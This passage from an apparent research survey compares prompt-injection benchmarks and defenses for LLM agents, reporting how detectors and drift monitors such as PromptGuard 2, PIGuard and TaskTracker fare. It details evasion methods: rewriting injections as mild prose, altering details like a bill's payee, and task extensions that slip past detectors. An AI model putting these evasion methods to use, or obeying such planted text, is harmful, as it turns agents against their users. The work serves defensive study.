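Two of the defenses still stopped most of the attacks. PromptArmor reduced the number of successful attacks across the three models from 35 of 120 to 10, and with Luna, the agent still completed 90% of the user's tasks under attack. CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions from the user's request before reading any outside data, reduced the number to 4 of 120, but its agents completed only 25 to 33% of the tasks. These results are evidence against the idea that defenses generally miss attacks close to the user's task, especially since PromptArmor reads text and does not check actions.

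MELON did worse, with 8 of 40 rewritten attacks succeeding against Luna, one more than without it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task hidden and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs, on the theory that only planted text could have caused them. The added condition may explain the result better than the subject does, because planted text that takes effect only when the user makes a certain kind of request can stay inactive in a run where that request is missing.

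Luna's results can't be used to measure whether a defense widens the gap between distant and close attacks, because the original attacks never succeeded against it. Meta-SecAlign can be roughly compared with Llama 3.3 70B, the model its developers trained it from. The original attacks succeeded twice against Llama and never against Meta-SecAlign, while the rewritten ones succeeded 10 times against Llama and 7 times against Meta-SecAlign. That fits the prediction that training on hijackings helps less against closer attacks. But a drop from two to zero could easily be due to chance, and the rewritten cases differ from the originals in several ways, including what counts as success. None of the rewritten cases adds an action, so they test changed details rather than task extensions.

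### AgentPI's five attacks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced the AgentPI benchmark in their review of the field, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. The five earlier benchmarks they examined, including *AgentDojo*, mostly contain tasks that an agent can plan from the user's prompt alone. A defense can do well on these tasks by ignoring whatever the agent reads along the way. By their count, 34 of 41 published defenses cannot support tasks in which the user has authorized the agent to act on what it finds.

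AgentPI has five kinds of these tasks, each with a matching attack:

| What the user's task requires | What the attacker tries to change |
|---|---|
| Calling a tool the user named | The tool the agent calls |
| Copying a value, such as an account number, into a tool call | The value |
| Choosing between two actions based on a fact | The fact, so that the agent takes the wrong branch |
| Calculating something, such as a minimum | The result |
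| Following the instructions in a file | The instructions, by adding a command beyond what the user meant to authorize |

The attack on copied values changes a detail. The last attack is closest to a task extension, because the user asked the agent to follow the file and the attacker adds something to it.

Wang and colleagues ran eight defenses on GPT-4o mini. MELON and Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, reduced the success rates of the first and last attacks to nearly zero. The attacks on values, branches and calculations still succeeded often. Wang and colleagues conclude that defenses of this kind check whether a tool call is allowed but not whether the reasoning behind it is sound. That may understate how well these defenses work, because the paper also reports success rates below 50% for attacks on the agent's reasoning, compared with more than 70% without a defense.

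The result for the last attack goes against the expectation that additions are harder to stop than replacements. Progent succeeded against that attack, but its agent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks when nobody was attacking, and Wang and colleagues attribute its short running times to early refusals. A defense that refuses most of the instructions in a file will block the attacker's command along with the user's instructions. The four defenses that only changed the prompt left the agent useful but hardly any safer.

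### Tasks that need outside instructions

*AgentDyn* was designed to expose defenses that succeed by refusing. It has 60 user tasks in shopping, software development on GitHub and daily life, which it pairs with 28 attacker goals to make 560 test cases. In every task, the agent has to change its plan as it learns more and follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a prompt to log in before paying. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of *AgentDojo*'s 97 tasks require this kind of replanning.

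They tested ten defenses. The table gives results for GPT-4o, except in the last two rows, which compare Meta-SecAlign with the model its developers started from.

| Defense | How it works | Clean tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
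| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as data | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Discards a tool result if a classifier flags it | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Classifies tool results | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Classifies tool results | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools before the agent starts | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the sequence of actions before the agent starts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
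| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the run | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then judges departures from it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| None (Llama 3.3 70B) | | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | Trains the model to ignore injected commands | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Prompt sandwiching, spotlighting and PromptGuard 2 each let through more than a quarter of the attacks. PromptGuard 2 also lost most of its usefulness under attack, because it discards entire tool results, including information the task needs. The other six defenses on GPT-4o kept the attack success rate below 5%, but all blocked a great deal of legitimate work. The best of the six, DRIFT, completed 30% of the clean tasks, compared with 53.3% without a defense.

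These failures have different causes. PIGuard and ProtectAI failed to distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. The broad rule against instructions in outside data has the same problem. Tool Filter and CaMeL fix the tools or steps before the agent discovers what the task requires. Progent adjusts during the task, but it assigned permissions poorly when there were many tools, and its errors accumulated over long tasks.

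Meta-SecAlign is the most interesting case for extensions because it completed 55% of the tasks that depend on an instruction in outside content. It must therefore distinguish between such instructions in some way rather than ignore them all, and relevance to the user's task is one plausible cue.

*AgentDyn* can't test that explanation because its attacker goals are generic. Li and colleagues wanted attacks that would work on many users, so they avoided information specific to any one user, and they paired every goal with every task, as *AgentDojo* does. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign still succeeded more often on *AgentDyn* (9.0%) than on *AgentDojo* (1.9%). The comparison with plain Llama is less informative because Llama completed only 10% of the clean tasks, so it may have resisted some attacks only because it couldn't carry out the attacker's requests.

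Li and colleagues instructed every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, and the results also depend on that instruction. Without it, agents often stopped to ask and completed far fewer tasks. In real use, asking for confirmation might prevent an unauthorized email.

### Requests that leave the action open

In *AutoDojo*, Ma and colleagues sort user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, as when the user asks the agent to change their address and includes the new one. A "param-open" request gives the action but leaves a detail to be read elsewhere, as when the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file. An "action-open" request leaves the action itself to outside content, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list posted online.

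They then automatically rewrote *AgentDojo*'s attacks for each defended agent. PIGuard had blocked every built-in attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. The rate was 17.3% for fully specified requests and 54.2% for action-open ones. With ProtectAI, attacks on action-open requests succeeded more than eleven times as often as attacks on fully specified ones.

The gap exists because an attacker has less need to give a command when the user has already told the agent to act on what it reads. The planted text can look like ordinary data, so a filter that searches for commands has little to find. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The built-in attack adds a separate transfer request to the file, and PIGuard removes it. In the rewritten version, the bill lists the attacker's account as the payee, and the agent pays it.

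The attacker's goal is the same in both versions, but the first adds a separate task and the second changes a detail of the payment the user requested. A benchmark's list of goals therefore doesn't fully determine how close its attacks are to the user's task. A goal that Chang and colleagues would label off-topic can become on-topic depending on how the attacker presents it.

It is less clear whether the filters widened the gap between kinds of request. With no defense, the built-in attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded on 43.3% of fully specified requests, 63.9% of param-open ones and 87.5% of action-open ones. The last rate is about twice the first. With PIGuard and rewritten attacks it is about three times the first, but that comparison changes both the attacks and the defense. On Gemini 2.5 Flash in the banking suite, the gap for rewritten attacks was nearly fivefold even without a defense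 (13.9% and 66.7%).

The action-open figures also come from few tasks. In the three suites, 4 of the 57 user tasks are action-open, and they make up 24 of the 389 attack cases, so the 54.2% success rate represents 13 successful attacks. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on *AgentDyn*, where 12 of 60 tasks are action-open. The pattern held in the GitHub and shopping suites, although shopping has just one action-open task. It didn't appear in the daily-life suite, where attacks on GPT-4o mini without a defense succeeded more than 66% of the time for every kind of request. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents in that suite make similar tool calls whatever the request, and so encounter the planted text about equally often. If so, differences in exposure to the text might explain part of the gap in the other suites.

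Three defenses that restrict actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, avoided the problem on *AgentDojo*, keeping attack success rates at or below 11% for every kind of request. ROPE blocks a sensitive tool call if an important value came from untrusted content. For many action-open requests, Progent and DRIFT permitted only read-only tools, so the planted text could not make the agent change anything. Progent and ROPE lowered the completion rate on clean tasks by at most 7 percentage points, while DRIFT lowered it by 18 points on GPT-4o mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. On *AgentDyn*, however, Progent again left agents almost unable to work.

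A policy that permits only reading is also a poor fit for a request to carry out a to-do list, because it blocks the genuine entries along with the planted one. If the genuine and planted entries look alike and the agent can't check who wrote them, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies.

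## Tests of detectors that read the incoming text

A text detector reads each tool result before the agent does and discards whatever looks like an injection. It is usually a small classifier that developers can add without changing the agent. On *AgentDyn*, PIGuard and ProtectAI kept attack success below 2% but blocked most legitimate work. The attackers' goals there were generic, so the results don't show why a detector would miss a task extension. The extension might get through because it fits the user's task, or because ordinary office requests have mild wording.

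### How a score becomes a decision

The detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which developers usually treat as the probability that the text contains an attack, and flags anything above a threshold. To set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, developers score harmless inputs and pick a value that only 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 harmless tool results, that value lies between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores. The detection rate is the share of tool results containing injections that score above the threshold.

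A detector that flags 1% of harmless results can disrupt far more than 1% of an agent's runs, because an agent reads many results in each run. If false alarms were independent, an agent that makes 20 tool calls per run would have at least one harmless result flagged in about 18% of its runs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) therefore counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any harmless result. At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool results in *AgentDojo*, including one that only confirmed a password change. These false alarms were enough to block 59.8% of the tasks.

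A detector's threshold also depends on the harmless inputs used to set it. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds for three detectors to give a 1% false-positive rate on standalone prompts, then applied them to emails and tables. The false-positive rate rose to 39.7% for the second version of ProtectAI's detector, 14.5% for the larger of Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models and 2.7% for the smaller one.

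### Harmful content or the presence of an instruction

Biswas tested whether these detectors respond to what an instruction asks for or to its presence inside a document. Some instructions were obviously harmful, such as promoting a scam, while others had harmless wording, such as asking for the answer in emojis. Each instruction appeared both alone and in a document, and the instructions and documents stayed the same throughout.

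A detector that responds to content should score the harmful instructions higher wherever they appear. A detector that recognizes injections should score the embedded instructions higher, because a request for emojis is legitimate when a user types it but is an injection when it appears in someone else's email. The table gives the average scores.

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
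|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22 million parameters) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A harmlessly worded instruction in a document is still an injection, but its average scores were only 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, harmful wording raised the score much more than placing the instruction in a document did. Biswas concludes that the Prompt Guard 2 family responds to harmful content and barely to structure. This fits the larger model well but not the smaller one. Harmful wording hardly affected the smaller model's scores for standalone instructions, and its scores dropped sharply when the instruction was in a document.

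ProtectAI's detector has a different weakness: it scores an instruction much lower when an ordinary document surrounds it. The harmless instruction scored 0.523 alone and 0.070 in a document. To test whether the extra length caused the drop, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of either coherent text or neutral padding. The average score was 0.007 in the coherent text and 0.600 in the padding, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. A request on the document's own subject might be even harder to detect, but the experiment didn't test that.

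Some injections were still caught despite the low averages, because the thresholds were also very low, at 0.028 for ProtectAI and 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2. Both detectors' averages for embedded harmless instructions are above those thresholds. In a larger test with injections of both kinds, ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of the harmlessly worded ones, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%. Of the harmful ones, ProtectAI missed 65%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 22%, and the smaller missed 90%. Biswas then reset the thresholds to allow 1% false positives on the emails and tables themselves. The larger Prompt Guard 2 still did better on harmful injections, but it now missed 68% of them and 96% of the harmlessly worded ones.

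These detectors may respond to more than harmful content. When Biswas appended a sentence addressed to the detector, the larger Prompt Guard 2's miss rate fell from 55.7% to 4.3%. The sentence promoted no scam but used the vocabulary of an attack. Prompt Guard 2 seems to respond to conspicuous wording, whether the text is harmful or openly manipulative.

Rewriting injections as innocuous prose made them harder to detect. Biswas had a language model rewrite 91 injections this way while keeping the requested action, then selected the lowest-scoring version of each injection for each detector. The miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and from 64.8% to 86.8% for ProtectAI's detector. But the milder wording also made the injections less effective. Against a small undefended model, the originals worked on 38.5% of attempts, compared with 15.4% for the versions selected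 against Prompt Guard 2 and 19.8% for those selected against ProtectAI's detector.

### What BIPIA calls task-relevant

Biswas took the documents and embedded instructions from BIPIA, a benchmark that Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. It covers question answering, summarization and help with code, and contains 250 injected instructions. Those for text tasks fall into three groups:

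- Task-irrelevant instructions ask for a different, harmless job, such as analyzing the sentiment of a passage.
- Task-relevant instructions change the form of the answer to the user's own question, for example by encoding it, reversing it or translating it into a rare language, so that the user can't understand it.
- Targeted instructions insert content the attacker wants the user to see, such as advertising, scams or misinformation.

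Two further groups are passive attacks, which add code that monitors the user, and active attacks, which add code that damages or takes over a system.

"Task-relevant" in BIPIA therefore doesn't mean task extension. The model only writes a response, so it can't send an extra email. The equivalent in the invoice example would be a summary that reaches the right colleague in an unreadable code. That is closer to a changed detail than to an added task, though no recipient, amount or fact changes. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, classifies the groups similarly. It treats task-relevant instructions as altering the answer and task-irrelevant ones as replacing the user's task with another.

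The harmlessly worded injections in *Confidently Wrong* are essentially BIPIA's task-relevant group. Biswas calls them "hijack" because they override how the model was going to answer, but they are not hijackings in the sense used for the invoice, since the model still answers the user's question. Biswas left out the task-irrelevant group, reasoning that a detector is arguably right to give such harmless requests a low score.

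Yi and colleagues found that, when no detector was used, task-relevant and targeted instructions succeeded more often than task-irrelevant ones, especially against GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They suggest that models more readily accept requests that don't conflict with the original task. This agrees with the Task Alignment Benchmark's results for requests that merely sound relevant. The detection results mostly show the opposite pattern.

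### Detection by group

Liu tested fifteen detectors on BIPIA, along with two general-purpose models acting as judges, each with its own threshold set to give 1% false positives. Nearly all of them found the task-irrelevant injections hardest to catch. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and nothing else caught more than 20%. Sheltron, a small detector designed for agent inputs, caught 87% of the task-relevant injections.

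These results fit poorly with the argument that defenses recognize hijackings by their unrelated subject. Here, most detectors missed requests to do something else entirely, and at least one caught most of the requests that left the user's task in place. Sheltron's result also counts against Biswas's view that such detectors have a structural weakness that makes them miss these task-relevant injections.

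A likely explanation is that a detector that can't see the user's request can't tell when an injection is irrelevant to that request. At best, it can notice that a sentence doesn't suit the surrounding document. A request to analyze sentiment reads like ordinary work, but a request to answer in a cipher is strange in almost any email and resembles tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Liu didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, BIPIA's groups differ both in how odd the requests sound and in how they relate to the task.

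PIGuard was the exception because its training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, with and without injections. Liu tested it only on injected instructions from the other half of the benchmark, but these were similar and appeared in the same kinds of document. So a detector can learn to flag mild, unrelated requests if its attack examples include them.

#### Judges that know the user's request

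Liu gave each judge the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tries to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". One judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, caught 69% of BIPIA's passive code attacks and 61% of the active ones, but only 1% of the task-relevant injections.

This judge had the information that text-only detectors lack, so the 1% result could be strong evidence that relevance defeats detection, but the judge's prompt may also explain it. Liu asked the judge about unrequested actions or tasks, and an answer in a cipher is arguably neither. Liu also told it to let ordinary requests between people pass. Liu tried no other prompt and says that this leaves the cause unclear.

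Biswas used the same Qwen model as a judge and asked it whether the input contained a prompt injection. The model caught about 20% of much the same group while flagging only 0.1% of the harmless documents. The two tests used different documents and set their thresholds differently, but the gap suggests that the question Liu asked was at least part of the problem.

The wording of the question is a weaker explanation for the missed injections in the task-irrelevant group. An unrelated job is clearly a task the user didn't ask for, yet both judges caught no more than 20% of those injections. Perhaps they classified a polite request in an email as one person asking another for help.

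#### Results on agent data

To test detectors on inputs closer to real use, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from *AgentDojo* and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. Liu ran each call once in a clean environment and once with planted text, and labeled a result as injected if the two outputs differed. τ-bench includes no attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to product names. The table shows the share of injections caught at a 1% false positive rate.

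| Detector | BIPIA | *AgentDojo* | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters) | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Judge (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

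The judges caught 54 to 78% of the injections in agent data, more than most of the older detectors but fewer than the best specialized ones. Both judges are small models, and the Llama judge's result on *AgentDojo* is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 27 to 75%.

A detector's rank on BIPIA barely predicts its rank on AgentDojo. Liu attributes this to the form of the training inputs. PIGuard was trained on 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside τ-bench's tool results, it caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on the attack text didn't help. Horizon-Labs was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results. It ranked first on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and the test attacks.

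Liu's explanation supports the view that detectors learn whatever separates their examples, but the relevant difference here is the input's format, not its closeness to a task. The agent results can't show whether closeness also matters, because the planted goals in these two tests were not tailored to particular user tasks.

The tests also don't show how often detectors would wrongly flag helpful instructions. Horizon-Labs flagged none of *AgentDojo*'s harmless tool results and 0.7% of τ-bench's, but those results are mainly records, lists and confirmations, so a detector could pass this test and still block harmless instructions such as a recipe.

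### Attacks without an explicit instruction

An injection can also influence an agent without giving it any command. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 991 malicious texts, including comments, emails, image captions and parts of web pages, from five attacks on web agents. Two annotators agreed that 601 contained an explicit instruction. The other 390 came from two of the attacks and relied on content alone.

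One of these attacks adds an element to a web page so that the agent enters the user's personal details there. It allows a fairly clean comparison between injections with and without an explicit instruction. When the element carried an explicit instruction, Prompt Guard 2 caught every example, DataSentinel 98% and PromptArmor 92%. When it didn't, none of the five detectors caught any. The attacker wants the same personal details either way, so the goal's relation to the user's task doesn't explain the drop. For image captions without an explicit instruction, the best detector caught 8% and the other four caught none.

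The personal-details attack may be the closest to a task extension among the tests of text detectors, because an agent already filling in a form for the user would give the same information to one more recipient. *WAInjectBench* scores each piece of text by itself, without running an agent or supplying a user's request, so it can't compare this case with one where the user wanted something unrelated.

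Detectors can miss an injection even when it contains an explicit instruction. All 216 examples of a pop-up attack contained one, and no detector tested caught more than 1% of the examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues think the text around the instruction obscured it.

They also rewrote one set of malicious forum posts and issue reports by hand, removing the explicit instructions but keeping the attacker's intent. PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to judge the text, caught 70% of the originals but only 36% of the rewritten versions. In their main results it caught 61% of the originals, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop is consistent with Biswas's rewriting experiment.

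Each of the five detectors flagged at most 1.1% of 2,707 harmless pieces of text. If an alarm from any one detector were enough, the five together would flag 1.7%. A web page contains several pieces of text, so Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that the combination would flag about 15% of harmless forum and issue pages. They didn't specifically choose harmless texts that contain instructions, so these rates don't measure how often the detectors would block useful guidance.

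### Adding the user's task

To test whether detectors fail because they lack the user's request, Liu supplied it to Sheltron, which can accept it in a separate field. Detection on *AgentDojo* at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, the share of harmless τ-bench results that Sheltron flagged rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the test may only show that a model can't use an input it wasn't trained to handle.

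#### AlignSentinel

AlignSentinel, from Jia and colleagues, is trained on the relation between the tool result and the user's request. It uses a language model's attention values, which measure how much the model draws on one token while processing another. It collects these values from every layer of the model for each pair of a token in the tool result and a token in the request. A small network then assigns the tool result to one of three classes: misaligned instruction, aligned instruction or no instruction. On average, the model attends less to the user's request while it processes a misaligned instruction. Like drift detectors, AlignSentinel uses the model's internal state, but it does so to classify the incoming text.

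Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o generate tool results for 80 agents in eight fields, such as shopping and coding. Each agent has about 200 results with misaligned instructions, 100 with aligned ones and 100 with none. They trained AlignSentinel on eight agents in each field and tested it on the other two. On three underlying models, it missed at most 5% of the misaligned instructions on average and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless results, including those with aligned instructions. On the same kind of data, Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms but missed between 70% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the field.

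These attacks are only loosely on-topic, and they are closer to hijacking than to extension. GPT-4o wrote them to suit the agent's general function, not a particular user's request, and to redirect the agent from the intended task. In one example, the user asks a shopping assistant about promotions on fashion items, and the planted question is what people nearby have added to their wish lists. Both concern shopping, but the injection would probably be off-topic under Chang and colleagues' rules.

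The benchmark's aligned instructions are gentle suggestions, such as to check the product pages for discount codes. AlignSentinel could separate the classes partly by tone, because the benchmark isn't designed to test the same mild sentence under one request that permits it and another that doesn't. The low false-alarm rate is still useful evidence that a detector can tolerate helpful instructions. The rate was sometimes higher on an outside benchmark of general language tasks, where the simpler of AlignSentinel's two versions flagged up to 15% of harmless inputs and the better one up to 6%.

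#### The context-aware detector

The context-aware detector (CAD) of Liu and colleagues scores each sentence of a tool result and removes those it classifies as malicious. It takes the user's request as input, although the labels in its training data don't depend on that request. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, it cut the success rate of the benchmarks' built-in attacks from 59.6% to zero on *AgentDojo* and from 50.0% to 3.5% on *AgentDyn*. Attacks rewritten against the defended agent succeeded 8.0% of the time on *AgentDojo* and 8.6% on *AgentDyn*.

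Completion of clean tasks fell moderately, from 65.8% to 57.6% on *AgentDojo* and from 46.7% to 36.7% on *AgentDyn*. The *AgentDyn* result is more informative about harmless instructions, because every task in it requires the agent to follow at least one. In the same test, agents completed 20.0% of the tasks with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI.

Liu and colleagues also retrained CAD without the user's request. This made little difference on *AgentDojo*, but on *AgentDyn*, completion of clean tasks fell from 36.7% to 28.3%, and the success rate of the built-in attacks rose from 3.5% to 7.9%. The request seems to help the detector separate useful instructions from malicious ones in complex tasks. Removing the surrounding sentences reduced clean task completion further, to 16.7%, so how well an instruction fit the document mattered more than how well it fit the user's task.

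Both benchmarks pair user tasks with generic attacker goals, so these results are again mostly about off-topic injections. They also show that making a detector very strict can prevent the agent from completing legitimate tasks. When Liu and colleagues retrained CAD with paraphrased attacks as 5% of the effective training data, it stopped every rewritten attack on *AgentDojo*, but the agent then completed only 41.7% of the clean tasks there and 3.3% of those on *AgentDyn*.

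Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when an instruction is in a sentence the task also needs, CAD can remove it only by deleting the whole sentence. Injections that change a detail of the task often take this form. If a bill names the attacker's account as the payee, deleting that sentence blocks the payment, and leaving it in sends the money to the attacker.

### Relevance to the task, mild wording and authority

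The evidence that mild wording helps injections evade detectors is the strongest, because several experiments changed the text but kept the attacker's goal. Biswas's rewrites, the personal-details attack and the rewritten forum posts all became much harder to detect. BIPIA's task-irrelevant group shows that even a request unrelated to the user's task can escape most detectors if it sounds harmless.

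There is much less evidence that relevance itself causes misses. None of these tests held tone constant while varying how close the request was to the user's task. A text-only detector can't measure that closeness, so relevance could affect its results only indirectly, for instance because on-topic requests tend to sound ordinary or suit the surrounding document. Only the 1% from Liu's Qwen judge seems to show a direct effect, and the judge's prompt may explain it.

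*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) helps separate the effect of an attack's relevance to the task from the effect of its form. In all 90 of its cases, the attacker stays within the user's task by tampering with a decision the task requires. With a defense that detects and removes injections, attacks on the agent's objective succeeded only 2.4% of the time, but attacks that falsify what the agent observes succeeded 9.5% of the time, and those that falsify the current state of the task 12.1%. Without the defense, falsified observations had been no more successful than attacks on the objective, so the defense appears to have created the gap between them. Both kinds of attack concern the user's task, so relevance can't explain that gap. The more likely reason is that false information looks less like an instruction.

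The most basic failure concerns authority, and neither wording nor relevance explains it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran Prompt Guard 2 on pairs of work emails that differ in one clause. One version makes an ordinary request to the user, and the other claims an authorization that the user may not have given. Given one email of each kind, the detector scores the one claiming authorization higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a detector that always scored that email higher couldn't determine whether the agent should act, because that depends on what the user delegated.

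A task extension, such as a request to send a copy of an invoice summary to another address, is mild without any effort from the attacker, fits the document, and would be legitimate for some users. An attacker with an unrelated goal can also word the injection mildly, but in Biswas's experiment doing so cut the success rate by about half or more. Nobody has tested whether task extensions avoid that drop.

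## Tests of drift detectors

Drift detectors observe what a document does to the agent, while text detectors judge only the document. Drift detectors should be the most likely of all the defenses to miss extensions, because an agent that emails the colleague and then sends a copy to an outside address has hardly left its task. Three detectors look for drift in different places: TaskTracker in the model's internal state, DriftNet in the recorded sequence of actions, and MELON in what the agent does when the user's request is removed.

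### How TaskTracker works

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, define task drift as a departure from the user's instructions that outside data causes. Their detector, TaskTracker, measures it from activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. It works in four steps:

1. The model processes the user's request alone, inside a fixed prompt that asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out. TaskTracker records the activations at the last token, before the model writes anything.
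2. The model processes the request and the outside data together, inside the same prompt, and TaskTracker records the activations again.
3. TaskTracker subtracts the first set of activations from the second.
4. A linear classifier turns the difference into a score between 0 and 1.

For one layer, the calculation is

Δ = Act(request + data) − Act(request)

score = σ(w·Δ + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ is the logistic function, as in SecAlign's loss. The subtraction should cancel much of what comes from the user's own request, so that a compound request doesn't look like an attack. This seems to work, since clean examples in which the user asked for two things could still be told apart from attacks, even though every training example had only one user task.

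The training set has 418,110 clean examples and the same number of poisoned ones. Each example contains a Wikipedia paragraph and a user task, either a question about the paragraph or a general job such as summarizing it. Each poisoned example also contains a trivia question, another general job or an instruction from a public dataset, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph. Abdelnabi and colleagues deliberately left out malicious instructions and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training).

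They then tested the detector on 31,134 clean and 31,134 poisoned examples, whose injections were coding tasks, harmful questions and jailbreaks. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. At the best layer, the AUC was at least 0.99 on all six models, which had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. An AUC that high doesn't guarantee good detection at a 1% false-positive rate, but it is impressive for attacks so unlike the training examples. On a private set of about 13,000 harder examples, some with long documents or tool use, the AUC was 0.934, and retraining raised it to 0.989.

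### Injections about the same text

Most of these injections were unrelated to the user's task because the injected tasks came from separate datasets. In one example, the user asks how a type of computer network addresses its packets, and the injected task is to list even numbers. A detector could do well on such data by flagging the change of subject.

Abdelnabi and colleagues checked for this by making both tasks questions about the same paragraph, one from the user and one planted in the text. On the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3, the AUC was 0.999 at three of the five layers they tested. But the AUCs at all five layers are identical to those from another experiment where the user and the attacker asked for translations into different languages. Two datasets are unlikely to agree that closely, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

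A follow-up test makes this less of a problem. It used the same poisoned examples but added a second question to the clean paragraphs, in ordinary prose that asked and answered it. The AUC was close to chance at the two earliest layers but between 0.989 and 0.997 at the other three. Both sets of paragraphs had the same subject and questions, so the detector must have been responding to the form of the planted question.

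These tests use question-answering tasks on one small model and involve no tool calls, but they suggest that TaskTracker doesn't need a change of subject to detect drift.

### A change of task or a second instruction

TaskTracker's difference could measure either how far the model has moved from the user's task or whether the data contains anything the model takes as an instruction. If it measures distance from the task, both the outside copy and a recipe that the user wants followed should produce a weak signal. If it detects instructions instead, the outside copy should produce a strong signal, but the recipe may too.

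Several of the paper's results favor the second explanation, including some from another version of the detector, which learns a distance between the two sets of activations. On the Mixtral model, the average distance was 0.55 for clean examples and 1.57 for poisoned ones. It was still 1.57 when the planted text was presented as a step toward the user's task. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this framing lowered the distance only from 1.30 to 1.18, compared with 0.20 for clean examples. The distances were also similar whether or not the model carried out the planted task, which is hard to explain if they measure a departure from the user's task.

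Harmless instructions also raised the signal. Abdelnabi and colleagues had Mixtral summarize 1,000 recorded chatbot conversations, which contain many requests. The average distance was 1.15, closer to the distances for poisoned examples than to those for clean ones. When the prompt emphatically told the model to ignore instructions in the conversation, the average fell to 0.54. So the signal seems to depend on whether the model is likely to treat the text as an instruction to itself.

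This fits the paper's stated aim of treating any execution of instructions from outside data as a malfunction, even when the instructions are harmless. Abdelnabi and colleagues are still unsure what the activations capture. They suggest that the activations may reflect sentence structure more than meaning, because detection works from early layers, although the early layers failed in the test with naturally phrased questions.

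Despite its name, TaskTracker should therefore catch the outside copy in the invoice example about as well as the contact list. It will probably also raise false alarms, because none of its clean training examples has a user who wants the document's instructions followed. It may miss a false account number that the invoice simply states, since the model then receives no second instruction. The attention measurements in *Reasoning Hijacking* are consistent with this, as false rules produced a weaker signal than takeover attacks.

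### TaskTracker in the LLMail-Inject competition

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that tested TaskTracker against people trying to evade it. The 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant, hoping to make it send an email its user hadn't requested. They knew how the defenses worked and could make repeated attempts.

At levels 3 and 4, the user asks a question about a topic and the assistant retrieves ten relevant emails. At level 3, the question is about a project, and the attacker wants a one-word confirmation sent to an outside address. At level 4, the question is about a quarterly budget, and the attacker wants that quarter's profit forecast sent out. Level 4 closely resembles the outside copy in the invoice example, because it adds an action on the subject the user asked about.

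The table shows how many attempts the successful teams made before their first success. The last column gives the share of teams that succeeded at level 4 when the assistant used GPT-4o mini.

| Defense | Attempts, level 3 | Attempts, level 4 | Teams successful, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 46 | 55 | 60% |
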